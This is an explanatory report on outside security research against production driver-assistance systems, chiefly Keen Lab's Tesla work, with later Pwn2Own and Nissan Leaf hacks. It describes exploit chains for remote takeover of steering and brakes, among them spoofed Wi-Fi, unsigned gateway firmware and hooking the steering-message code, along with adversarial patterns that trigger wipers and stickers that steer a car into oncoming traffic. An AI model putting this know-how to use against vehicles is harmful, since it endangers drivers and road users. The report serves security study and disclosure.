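# Security research on commercial driving systems: Tesla Autopilot, Mobileye, openpilot and other production vehicles

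## Driver-assistance systems and how outsiders test them

Many new cars can hold their lane and keep a set distance from the car ahead. A computer steers and brakes using data from cameras, and in some models radar, while the driver supervises. Since the mid-2010s, people outside the manufacturers have tried to make these systems fail. They have broken into the computers, put stickers on roads and traffic signs, projected images onto streets and interfered with sensors.

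Outside researchers test production systems, meaning those sold to the public: Tesla's Autopilot, cameras and chips from the Israeli supplier Mobileye, sign recognition in cars from several large brands, and openpilot, open-source software from the American company comma.ai that owners install in ordinary cars. The best-known study is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese internet company Tencent. The lab took over the steering of a Tesla Model S and, in a separate experiment, misled its lane detection with small stickers on the road.

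### Level 2 and driverless operation

The industry sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed continuously, but *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, still describes the driver as "fully responsible" for driving. SAE's chart, reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), states that people using these features are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and that they must constantly supervise. Features that only warn the driver fall outside SAE's levels, though the looser term driver-assistance system (ADAS) also covers them.

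A driverless taxi operates at Level 4, which means it needs no human driver but works only within a limited service area. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions in which it is designed to work.

Tesla has products on both sides of this line. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can drive through city streets to a chosen destination but is still a Level 2 system (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). After German objections, Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Lambert's October 2026 article *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Tesla also runs robotaxis in six US metropolitan areas, though every car in the San Francisco Bay Area has a safety driver. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter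 of 2027, but only where its robotaxis already operate, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026).

An attack on a Level 2 car has to cause a dangerous movement that the driver fails to correct in time, but a driverless taxi may have nobody who can correct it.

### From a camera frame to the steering motor

In the traditional modular design, perception software finds the lanes, vehicles and signs, other modules estimate where the car is and what nearby traffic will do, and a planner chooses a path that a controller carries out. Keen Lab worked out how a real car does this by reverse-engineering the software of a 2018 Model S in enough detail to follow a single frame through the system.

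A camera behind the windshield captures a 1280-by-960-pixel image with a very wide brightness range. Software removes a few lines of the image that probably hold only diagnostic data, then applies tone mapping, which compresses the brightness range to one the neural network can accept. Keen Lab was surprised to find that a single large network handled most of the perception, with separate outputs for separate tasks. The lane output is a 416-by-640 grid of values that indicate where lane lines probably lie.

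Conventional code then picks lines out of the grid, fits control points to them, discards likely false detections and sorts the remaining lines by type. A tracking function follows the lanes from frame to frame and updates a virtual map of the car's surroundings. The controller locates the car on that map and chooses what to do. Keen Lab found that most of the controller's code dealt with strategy choices, not vision. The team did not try to decode it, reasoning that anyone who can influence the sensors can change the car's path without understanding the controller.

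To steer the car, a program on the Autopilot computer (the Tesla unit that processes camera images and issues driving commands) writes the chosen steering angle into a short message. A gateway chip passes the message to the CAN bus, the shared network that the car's control units use to exchange messages. The power-steering unit receives it, and its motor turns the wheels.

openpilot had a similar chain in 2020. DESOSA 2020's *from vision to architecture* (2020), an analysis of its source code, traced frames from a camera process to a model process, and traced commands from a control process to the car's CAN bus through a small interface device called the panda.

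*SoK*, a survey of AI security in autonomous driving by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), reported that industry overwhelmingly preferred modular designs because they are easier to debug and engineers can write safety rules directly into them. The alternative is end-to-end driving, which trains one model on the whole task, from sensor input to driving action. The survey regarded it as fit only for demonstrations, but Tesla adopted it in 2024 with FSD version 12, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. They put version 14 at roughly 30 times the size of version 12 and note that it also takes in sound, for example to detect sirens. Their account is sympathetic to the industry and relies on unconfirmed reports for some of version 14's internal structure, but the move to end-to-end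 driving is not in doubt.

Driving systems called "end-to-end" usually still run other software after the neural network. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that many such models output waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through, which a conventional controller turns into steering and acceleration. Like Tesla, comma.ai has moved toward end-to-end driving. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues trained a driving policy inside a learned simulator and then ran it in a real driver-assistance system. Hand-written rules can remain alongside the learned part. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted openpilot's model for a driving competition, controlled speed through a rule-based layer that used the shipped model's estimate of the vehicle ahead.

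End-to-end design gives outsiders fewer useful places to measure an attack. Keen Lab could measure an attack on lane detection because the lane grid sat at a known point in the program and the later stages depended on it. A newer network may have no such grid, or may produce one mainly for the dashboard display, in which case corrupting it would show little about the steering. Older findings also become less applicable. Removing hand-written lane rules removes any weakness in them, but the same stickers might still affect the new software.

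### Two routes of attack

One way to attack a car is to exploit a flaw in its software or hardware, run code on a control unit and send commands from there. Keen Lab's takeover of the steering worked this way. An attacker who can send steering messages doesn't need to fool the camera, so the neural network hardly matters. Once the manufacturer knows about the flaw, it can usually fix it with a software update.

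The other route is to manipulate what the sensors perceive without tampering with the computers. Keen Lab did this with its stickers and with its attack on the automatic wipers, which used a picture on a screen. Neither attack required breaking into the target car. This kind of weakness is harder for a manufacturer to fix because the cause may be a network that responds badly to an unusual scene rather than a faulty line of code.

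Other authors cut the field more finely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes disturbed inputs, tampering with the software pipeline and disruption of the network; the last two both count as intrusion. *AD²* (2026) deals with camera attacks only and separates three sorts:

- digital attacks, which alter the image data directly;
- physical attacks, which alter or add objects in the scene;
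- physics-based attacks, which exploit the sensor hardware, for instance by using sound to disturb a camera's image stabilizer until the picture blurs.

Someone who can rewrite pixels inside the Autopilot computer can probably also command the steering, so they would have little reason to use a digital attack on a production car. Researchers mostly use digital attacks as a step toward attacks they can print or project.

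An attacker can also tamper with a driving model before the car is built, by planting bad examples in the training data. This is called a poisoning attack, whereas an evasion attack manipulates the input to a finished model. Outsiders do not normally have access to a carmaker's training data, and their experiments on production cars are evasion attacks.

### Four kinds of access

How much an experiment can establish depends heavily on what the researchers could get at.

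Root access to a Tesla's computer, meaning full administrative control, let Keen Lab intercept a frame just before it reached the neural network, substitute another image and read the resulting output. Because each image produces a numerical output, a researcher can tell a near miss from a complete failure and can change one thing at a time. Keen Lab still could not see inside the network, because Tesla had converted the calculations to 8-bit integers and some layers existed only as compiled private code. Each trial image also took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need huge numbers of attempts. Images inserted behind the lens are not affected by distance, glare or a dirty windshield, so success with one does not show that a printed sticker would work. The findings strictly apply to only one hardware and software version.

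Some researchers test an ordinary car from the outside and can observe only its display and movements. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early example, tested altered speed-limit signs on a commercial car. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure and recorded what the dashboard displayed.

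This is the most direct test of the product people buy, with all its filters and safeguards in place, but it does little to explain the result. The three cars that could read speed limits displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign, so a blank screen did not show when or where detection had failed. Researchers also cannot tell from the display how the car would have driven. Testing is slow because each pass gives only one yes-or-no result, and the team made three passes at 5 mph for each set-up.

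Outsiders can test an aftermarket unit or an open-source system. Mobileye has sold cameras that owners can add to older cars for collision and lane warnings. A researcher can put one in front of a screen and test commercial vision software cheaply, but because the unit only gives warnings, the test doesn't reveal how a car would brake or steer. With openpilot, anyone can read the code, run the model on a desktop computer and then drive a real car with the same software. However, comma.ai trains its own model on its own data, so a flaw in it may not exist in Tesla's or Toyota's own software.

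In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues used voltage glitching on a Tesla Autopilot board outside a car. This technique briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip skips or miscomputes a security check. Physical possession of the board allows attacks that would be impractical in traffic, and it can yield software and cryptographic keys that driving a car past a test sign would not reveal. The team argues that this access lets third parties look for privacy violations and weaknesses to adversarial attacks, but that the opportunity for such analysis is disappearing. A bench experiment does not show how a car behaves on the road or that anyone could get into the same computer remotely.

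### The vocabulary of attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Keen Lab illustrates this with a well-known photograph of a panda. A network labeled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, the network labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On a road, a few marks on the asphalt might have a similar effect if a lane detector detects them as a lane line.

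In a *white-box* attack, the attacker fully knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes to the input will shift the output most. For example, a researcher can compute a road pattern that pushes the path planned by openpilot's model to the left. A *black-box* attacker can observe only the model's outputs or behavior, and might try different stickers on a stop sign to see whether the sign still appears on the dashboard. Both terms describe what the attacker knows about the model, regardless of their access to the car. Keen Lab had to treat the network as a black box even though it had root access to the Autopilot computer.

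Attackers can also have partial access. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a "hard-label" setting, in which the attacker sees only the final answer without any score, roughly as someone reading a dashboard would. Sun and colleagues consider a "graybox" case, in which the attacker has the model's weights, or a similar model, but cannot see the target car's live outputs or planned route.

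In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a model that is open to inspection and then tries it on another whose internals are unknown. Wang and colleagues designed stickers against two public object detectors and then tested them on the four cars. This is the most realistic approach for an attacker with no inside access, but it can fail because the two models may not share a weakness.

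Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss a real object, such as a stop sign with a sticker on it. An *appearing attack* makes the system detect something that isn't there, such as a stop sign where someone has only put up a poster.

The most important distinction for judging the evidence is between *model-level* and *system-level* success. An attack succeeds at the model level when the neural network gives a wrong answer on single images, and at the system level when the whole car displays or does the wrong thing. Making the network miss a stop sign in a few frames is a model-level success, which becomes a system-level success if the car then drives through the junction. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps an attacker has to cross. A change to pixels has to become something that can exist in the physical world, and the resulting error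 has to carry through the rest of the driving software. A missed object may not matter if it is still far away, or if the tracking software already has a record of it.

Stages after detection, such as sign memory, can greatly change an attack's outcome. In three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a sign shown for one second was still in memory a minute after the team covered it, and the memory cleared only once the car had passed the spot. Because a single detection is enough to store a sign in such a car, an appearing attack needs to work only once, while a hiding attack has to work at every moment when detection is possible.

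An attack that often fools an object detector can still fail to change how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed stop signs carrying attack patterns from earlier papers and measured how often object detectors missed them. The most effective pattern had a 71.2% success rate. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and ran it toward the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. None of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 meters to brake, and with one of the patterns the sign was still detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters away, which was more than enough for the tracker to keep following it.

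The zero came from a simulated car, not a production car, so it should not be read as a safety record. It also depended on the attack design. When the same team redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

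## Keen Lab's remote control of a Tesla's steering

Keen Lab steered a Model S with a game controller by sending commands from the car's Autopilot computer. The work built on two earlier intrusions. In 2016 the lab broke into Tesla cars wirelessly and reached the CAN bus, and in 2017 it did so again and also gained root access to the Autopilot computer. The steering experiment began with that kind of access, so it shows what someone already inside the computer could make the car do. How an outsider could get in is a separate question with its own evidence.

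### The 2016 intrusion

Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) announced remote control of an unmodified Model S, both parked and driving. Fortune (2016) reported that in the accompanying video, the researchers engaged the brake on a moving car, turned on its wipers and opened its trunk. According to Autoblog (2016), they did the braking from 12 miles away. The team explained the method a year later at Black Hat, a security conference.

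*Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes how the researchers gained access through the car's Wi-Fi. Tesla's body shops and charging stations offered customers a network called Tesla Guest, and many cars had saved it and would reconnect automatically. The researchers could set up a hotspot with the same name and send the car's web browser to a page they controlled. They believed that a deceptive link or a mistyped address could also bring the browser to such a page over the cellular connection.

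The browser used such an old version of the WebKit engine that one of the two flaws the researchers exploited had been public since 2011. A Linux security module called AppArmor restricted what the browser could access, but AppArmor depends on a secure kernel, the core of the operating system, and Tesla's kernel still had a well-known flaw from 2013. The researchers used that flaw to gain root access to the central display and turn AppArmor off.

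From the display, the team could log in to the instrument cluster as root without a password. The gateway, which connects the display's network to the CAN buses, required a fixed password, which they read from the gateway's firmware.

The team then replaced the gateway's firmware. The update process used checksums to catch accidental damage but required no digital signature to prove that Tesla had written the file, so anyone could alter the software and calculate a new checksum. The modified gateway sent any CAN messages the team chose, even while the car was running, and could also block messages. Some units reject dangerous requests, such as opening the trunk, when the car is at speed. Blocking the speed messages removed that safeguard.

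In another test, the researchers put the stability-control unit into a diagnostic mode at low speed, and the car lost power assistance for steering and brakes. A driver could still steer and stop, but with more effort. None of this involved the Autopilot computer.

Tesla released a fix, version 7.1 (2.36.31), within ten days of the report. It told AFP, in *Tesla fixes security in Model S after Chinese hack* (2016), that the attack worked only when the browser was in use and the car was connected to a nearby malicious hotspot. It called the risk to customers very low and promised Keen Lab a reward under its bug-bounty program, which then paid between $100 and $10,000 per report. The hotspot requirement applies to the Wi-Fi attack, but not to the cellular one that the researchers thought possible.

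Besides patching the individual flaws, Tesla tightened the restrictions on the browser, later moved to a much newer kernel, and introduced code signing, so that the gateway would check for Tesla's signature before installing an update.

### From the central display to the Autopilot computer

Less than a year later, Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported a complete new attack chain that bypassed the code signing. Nie, Liu and colleagues presented the details at Black Hat in *Over-the-Air* (2018). They tested the display and gateway flaws on a Model S and a Model X.

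The browser was still easy to exploit. Tesla had fixed the two flaws from the year before but kept the same old version of WebKit, and the team needed only one more flaw in it. The kernel had become much harder to exploit because Tesla had closed almost all the well-known holes. The team found a new one in an Nvidia memory driver that the browser still had permission to use, which again gave them root access to the display.

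The team bypassed the gateway's signature check without breaking its cryptography. The gateway ran an update file with one particular name at startup, and its software stopped anyone from giving an unsigned file that name. However, the file-system code cleaned up file names after the check, so a slightly altered name could pass and then become the forbidden one. The startup code didn't verify the signature again. Once past the gateway, the team could also reprogram the door and light controllers, which checked new firmware only for accidental corruption. They used this to make a Model X perform their own version of its light-and-door show.

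The researchers reached the Autopilot computer directly from the central display, without going through the gateway. The computer offered very few outside connections, but it ran an update program that had root access and took instructions from the display. Only some of the program's commands required a login. One that did not, recently added for factory use, could change how the updater handled a later installation request. By sending this command and then an installation request, the researchers got the updater to return a file containing the password for a maintenance account that could run any command as root.

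The design relied on the display sending only legitimate update instructions. That assumption is reasonable unless an attacker takes over the display, which also loads untrusted web pages.

*Over-the-Air* lists a Model X with software 17.17.4 as the test car for the Autopilot flaw, although Tencent Keen Security Lab's later summary refers to a Model S. The researchers believed theirs was the first public demonstration of hacking an Autopilot module.

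Tesla had patched the reported flaws over the air in July 2017, with version 8.1 (17.26.0), and Keen Lab said most active cars had received the update by the time of the announcement. SecurityWeek's *Tesla Model X Hacked by Chinese Experts* describes the 2017 video, in which the team controlled the brakes while the car was moving and unlocked the doors while it was parked. Tesla replied that a victim would have had to use the car's browser and receive malicious content through "a very unlikely" set of circumstances, and that it knew of no affected customer. It also said its recent improvements had made the demonstration harder. The kernel stage of the attack supports this claim, since the team could use a flaw known since 2013 in its 2016 attack but had to find a new one a year later.

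### How a false angle passed the checks

For the steering experiment, published in 2019, Keen Lab used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. The lab had root access through another flaw in the updater, which Tesla fixed in release 2018.24.

An attacker with root access to the Autopilot computer still cannot send commands directly to the power steering. The computer has two CAN connections of its own, one to the radars and one to a private bus that it shares with a coprocessor. The power-steering unit is on the chassis bus, which only the coprocessor can reach. The main processor therefore wraps each command in a network packet and sends it to the coprocessor, which unwraps it and places it on the right bus. This coprocessor, called "lizard brain" internally, is separate from the gateway that the lab had reprogrammed in 2016 and 2017.

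A steering message contains the requested angle and a field that declares what kind of control is active. It also has two safeguards:

- a counter, which goes up by one with each message and exposes missing or repeated ones;
- a checksum, which exposes messages damaged on the way.

Keen Lab lists a timestamp and the private bus as further protections. The private bus carries the same kind of information on a second path, so a message that appears on only one path can look wrong.

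These measures kept Tencent Keen Security Lab from controlling the steering just by injecting forged messages from the Autopilot computer into the coprocessor. The lab had worked out the message format, but the genuine program was still running and had its own count.

So the team modified that program, a service that composes the car's commands, instead of competing with it. They inserted code into the running service at the function that completes each steering message. By that point, the service had already added a valid counter and timestamp. The inserted code replaced the steering angle and ensured that the control field marked steering control as active. The message then went out by the normal route.

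Every downstream component received a well-formed message, in sequence, from the expected sender. The counter and checksum are meant to catch transmission faults, and there were none. The checksum also uses no secret key, so anyone who knows the formula can compute a correct one. Keen Lab does not explain in detail how its method satisfied the private bus, but presumably the altered service fed both paths.

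Cryptographic authentication may not have helped here. A secret key shared between the Autopilot computer and the power steering would block someone who had plugged into the bus, but an attacker inside the program that composes the commands could still get a false angle authenticated. A better defense against this attacker would be a separate unit that checks the command itself and rejects, say, a sharp turn at highway speed. The lab's results suggest that no such limit blocked its commands at speed, though the lab did not try to map every limit in the power-steering unit.

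### What the gamepad could do

To make the result visible, the team connected a gamepad to a mobile device over Bluetooth. The device turned the gamepad's signals into steering commands, and the altered service in the car fetched them over 3G or Wi-Fi. The car continuously sent back its actual steering angle so that the device could work out the next command. The effect depended on the driving mode:

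- **Parked:** the researchers could turn the wheels without limitation.
- **Just shifted from reverse to drive:** they could steer at around 8 km/h. The Autopilot computer apparently behaved as though the car were parking itself.
- **Adaptive cruise control at high speed:** they could again steer without limitation.
- **Cruise control off:** the report claims only that the steering could be compromised "by one chance", and it does not explain the phrase.

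Keen Lab's public summary describes the last case more strongly than the report does, stating that the gamepad worked even when the driver had not activated Autopilot. That is clearly true of a parked car and of one that has just left reverse. For ordinary manual driving at speed, the report supports perhaps brief interference but not continuous control.

The cruise-control result is the most serious one, but the lab did not report a test speed, a number of runs, a measured delay between gamepad and wheels, or whether a driver gripping the steering wheel could overpower the motor. The Register's *FYI* (2019) pointed out that the person with the gamepad sat in the front seat during the demonstration. The method also needed a constant connection to the car.

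Keen Lab claims to have proved that it could gain root access remotely and control the steering. Both parts of the claim have good support, but on different software versions. The lab's published wireless attack, which went from the browser to the Autopilot computer, worked on version 17.17.4. The lab tested steering control on version 2018.6.1, released after Tesla had fixed the flaws used in the 2017 attack. For that newer version, the lab published only the last step, a script for taking over the Autopilot computer from inside the car's network, with an option to run it from a connected computer. The gamepad's commands travelled wirelessly, but they went to a computer that the researchers already controlled.

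Someone with the 2017 exploit chain and the lab's knowledge of the steering messages could plausibly have combined the two on an unpatched car, so the steering result was more than a bench exercise. However, no published demonstration goes all the way from a malicious web page to a turning wheel on a single software version.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla said it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" with a security update in 2017 and another in 2018, both before the group reported this research to the company. The lab's dates for the fixes are consistent with this. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. Elon Musk called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual."

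Keen Lab had made Tesla's "security researcher hall of fame" in 2016 and 2017, and by 2019 the bounty program paid up to $15,000, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. But in its full statement, which Normile reproduced in *The Week in Tesla News* (2019), Tesla praised the "time, effort and skill" behind the lab's 2019 report and declared it ineligible for an award without giving a reason.

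In response to the wiper and lane findings, Tesla argued that a driver can easily override Autopilot. It did not make that argument about the gamepad steering attack, which it addressed by patching the software.

### Remote intrusions since then

Much of the later public work on breaking into Teslas comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws. The 2022 rules named the Autopilot computer, the gateway and the unit that controls access to the car as the three possible final targets (Berard and Dehors, 2022, *I feel a draft. Opening the doors and windows*). The French security company Synacktiv, where Berard and Dehors work, won repeatedly by attacking parts other than the Autopilot computer. In 2023 it attacked a Model 3's gateway and sent arbitrary CAN messages (VicOne, *Two Tesla Hacks Triumph at Pwn2Own Vancouver 2023*). In early 2024 it reached the central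 display through the cellular network and from there could send legitimate CAN messages, for example to open the doors or trunk (Berard and Dehors, *0-Click RCE on the Tesla Infotainment Through Cellular Network*).

In *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS Sensors*, Synacktiv's researchers Berard, Imbert and Dehors (2024) describe their next entry, which targeted the car's access-control unit. This unit authorizes driving and lets a phone or key card open the car. It also receives Bluetooth signals from the tire-pressure sensors. The vulnerability became public in 2025 as CVE-2025-2082, its number in the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities.

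The flaw was in code for a type of sensor that was not yet in production. When such a sensor joins the car, it sends a digital certificate in pieces, and the unit did not properly check where in memory each piece should go. A fake sensor could therefore overwrite nearby memory and run its own code. The unit had few of the usual defenses against this, and for instance allowed code to run from any region of memory.

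The team also had to get the car to accept a fake sensor. A Model 3 searches for its sensors again after more than 90 seconds at 25 km/h or above, in case the owner has swapped the wheels. If one is missing, the car tries to connect to a new one. The team used one small Bluetooth device to keep a real sensor busy and a second to pose as its replacement, and the driver did not have to click anything.

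The researchers ended the demonstration by sending a greeting to Tesla over the vehicle's CAN bus, which proved that they could send arbitrary messages. They won $200,000 and a Model 3. Their account shows no control of steering, braking or acceleration, and it does not mention the Autopilot computer. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) likewise describes only code execution and arbitrary CAN messages. It lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and March 28, 2024 as the date the flaw was reported to Tesla. Tesla fixed the flaw in version 2024.14, about a year before the advisory's release on April 30, 2025.

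The story returned in October 2026 in a Russian article with the alarming headline *Кто-то ещё управляет вашей Tesla* ("Someone else is controlling your Tesla"). The article itself is more careful, and Antipov (2026) notes that the attacker has to stay within Bluetooth range while the car drives, which practically rules out an attack on a random passing Tesla. Antipov adds that the published material does not even show a door opening or the car starting.

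Being able to send arbitrary CAN messages is serious, but Keen Lab's work shows that it does not guarantee control of the steering. On the team's Model S, correctly formatted messages injected from the Autopilot computer failed until the team altered the program that composed them. Synacktiv did not report trying to send a forged steering command from the Model 3's access-control unit, so it is unknown whether the car would have resisted one.

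The same researchers found this attack much easier than their three earlier Tesla entries and attributed the difference to the display's "good defense in depth". They recommended small, standalone control units as targets. Tesla seems to have strengthened the route Keen Lab used, while simpler computers elsewhere in the car lagged behind. Synacktiv got into the display again at the January 2026 contest, but through a USB connection rather than remotely, and the results mention no driving function (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

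In April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive presented a remote attack that reached the steering of another manufacturer's car, a 2020 Nissan Leaf, at Black Hat Asia (SecurityWeek, *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover*, 2025). The researchers turned the steering wheel while the car was stationary and while it was moving, but did not gain control of the throttle or brakes, according to centro.co.il's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025). The attack exploited a weakness in the car's Bluetooth, and Electrek (2025) reported that the researchers had prepared it on a test bench built with parts from eBay.

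PCAutomotive's route resembles Keen Lab's up to the last step. According to CyberInsider, the team crossed from the car's connected systems to its CAN buses and then, because the gateway filtered messages poorly, sent a diagnostic command to the driver-assistance unit, which turned the wheel. The car had a diagnostic function that moved the steering, so PCAutomotive apparently didn't need to rewrite a running program or match a counter.

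Newer in-car networks may not close such gaps by themselves. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that seven previously unknown flaws in the coming communication standards could let attackers take over key driver-assistance functions. The researchers also found that the new standard's core rules for sending messages and handling errors keep every known security weakness of the older versions.

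## Keen Lab's attacks on Tesla's wipers and lane detection

Keen Lab also used its root access to study how the Autopilot computer interprets camera images. The team tried to start the wipers on a dry windshield, keep the car from detecting a real lane line, and make it follow a line that did not exist. Each attack was meant to work from outside the car, using a screen or stickers, without compromising its computer.

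The test car had the same hardware and software as in the steering experiment. The researchers inserted code at two points in its vision software, which let them replace the camera's image with one of their own, read the network's score, change the image and try again.

Tencent Keen Security Lab could see an outline of the network's architecture but had to treat the network as a black box. The team therefore could not work backward through the layers to calculate how much each pixel affects the output (the gradient), the most efficient way to find the pixels worth changing.

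### Rain on a dry windshield

Tesla introduced camera-based automatic wipers in software update 2017.50.3. A conventional rain sensor measures the light reflected back from the windshield and starts the wipers when raindrops reduce it below a certain level. Tesla's system instead films the windshield with a 120-degree fisheye camera. A dedicated neural network, separate from the large one that handles lanes and vehicles, estimates the chance of moisture as a number between 0 and 1. Conventional code combines this "rainy score" with the driver's sensitivity setting and a few other conditions, then sends a speed to the wiper motor.

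The team started with the wipers because they involve no tracking or route planning. The software checks an input, compares the result with a threshold and sends a command. An uploaded image counted as a successful attack if its score passed the threshold (0.25 in the lab's example).

The researchers first tried existing black-box methods. One, zeroth-order optimization, estimates the gradient by changing parts of the image slightly and recording how the output changes. Another, the substitute attack, trains a copy of the network on the original's outputs and then attacks the copy, because an attack that works on the copy may also work on the original. Both methods need many queries, and each query to the car took at least a second. At that rate, changing each of the 1.2 million pixels in a 1280-by-960 image once would take two weeks. Practical versions of zeroth-order optimization sample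 only some of the pixels, but they still converged too slowly, and larger steps did not give good enough results.

The team then turned to particle swarm optimization, which needs only the score and makes few assumptions about the system that produces it. The method moves a group of candidate solutions around together, and each candidate learns from the others:

1. The program generates 50 random noise patterns, each the size of the image and limited in strength.
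2. It adds each pattern to the original image and has the Autopilot computer score the result.
3. It records the best version of each pattern so far, and the best version that any of the 50 has reached.
4. It moves every pattern toward a mixture of those two records.
5. It scores the moved patterns and repeats the process until the best score stops rising.

In the usual notation, a candidate at position *x* has a velocity *v*, which the program updates as

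*v* ← *wv* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*)

before adding *v* to *x*. Here *p* is the candidate's own best position and *g* is the best position of the whole swarm. The constant *w* preserves some of the previous movement, *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the pull of each record, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers that keep the candidates from all taking the same path.

One round takes 50 queries, or 50 seconds at one second each. Keen Lab reports only that the score levelled off after "several iterations", so a search may have taken minutes.

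In the lab's published example, a single search raised an image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the researchers could hardly tell the two versions apart. When they uploaded the altered image with the automatic wipers on, the wipers started moving very fast. The lab does not report how many other images it tried or how often the search succeeded.

### From uploaded noise to a television

Someone outside the car cannot alter every pixel in the camera's view, so the researchers confined the noise to a patch. This lowered the score but kept it above the threshold. The patch was still hard to reproduce physically because its exact shape and brightness mattered. They also tried limiting the number of changed points, but this worked poorly.

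Earlier physical attacks on road signs and faces were easier because the networks they targeted rely mainly on the part of the image the object occupies. The wiper network uses the whole image, since raindrops can land anywhere on the windshield.

The team solved this by including the real camera in the search. A screen displayed a pattern, the fisheye camera filmed it, the team read the rainy score from the computer, and the algorithm chose the next pattern. The lens distortion and the screen's brightness affected every score, so the search could no longer end with a pattern that worked only as a digital file.

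The choice of pattern mattered. The team first displayed salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) in both gray and color, but the score hardly rose. The researchers suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to capture such fine detail, and the fisheye lens also made the screen take up much less of the image.

Worley noise, a technique from computer graphics, worked much better. It scatters points over an area and shades each spot by its distance from the nearest point, which gives a texture like stone, water or living cells. Its shapes are larger than single dots, so a low-resolution camera is more likely to capture them. Keen Lab thought it might also work well on a network that responds mainly to texture. If so, this result is easier to explain than the first, because the noise may have raised the score partly by resembling a wet windshield.

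The lab reports that showing this pattern on a television had the same effect as sprinkling water on the glass. It gives no score for the television test, and no distance, lighting conditions or number of attempts.

The lab suggested that an attacker could put such a screen beside the road or on the back of the car ahead, noting that many Chinese taxis show advertisements in the rear window. It did not report testing either arrangement. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla said the television stood "directly in front of the windshield". Tesla said drivers would not face this situation and that it was neither a safety nor a security issue. It added that the automatic setting was still a beta feature and that owners could control the wipers manually.

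Tesla was right that wipers running on dry glass are mostly a nuisance. The experiment matters mainly because it showed that an image outside a production car could trigger one of the car's functions through the camera alone.

### Trying to erase a lane line

A lane detection error is more serious than a wiper error, because Autosteer, the Autopilot feature that keeps the car in its lane, relies on lane detection. Keen Lab first tried to make the software miss a real lane line, but ruled out covering the line or blinding the camera, since either would make any camera system fail.

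The network's lane grid is smaller than the camera image, so the researchers worked out which part of the image matched each part of the grid. They could then concentrate their changes on the line and the road next to it. They also adjusted the changes for perspective and gave them a definite size and shape, so that they would look like something that could lie on a road.

Keen Lab added strong noise to the left lane line in uploaded images, and the line disappeared from the output. Weaker noise barely changed the result. Patches placed around the line also removed it. Keen Lab put similar patches on a real road, and the car's central display then showed only the right lane line.

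These patches were the smallest change Tencent Keen Security Lab had made, but the lab still thought a driver would notice them. It concluded that the lane detector had "good robustness" and that an attacker would struggle to use unobtrusive markings to disable it on a moving Tesla. The researchers guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. They limited their praise to ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow or blowing sand.

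This is weaker evidence than a successful attack would be. A search that can only submit images and read the results may miss a pattern that a white-box method would find, and the lab does not report how many patterns or roads it tried. For the road test, it reports only what appeared on the display, so the effect on the steering is unknown.

### A false line across an intersection

A lane detector that works well on worn and half-hidden lines has to detect them from incomplete markings. Keen Lab tested whether Tesla's network would also detect a lane from far too little evidence. The researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence.

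They then pasted small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the normal lane markings stop, and let the car cross with Autosteer on. The software interpreted the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right, so the car headed too far left. Partway across, the camera detected the lane's real left-hand line on the far side of the intersection. The software treated it as the right-hand line, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

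The software's filters for false detections and its lane tracking did not prevent this. The lab concluded that the car's driving decision in this test depended only on lane detection by camera, and called this a potential high-risk design weakness. It proposed that the software recognize lanes meant for oncoming traffic, which could have allowed the car to ignore the false line.

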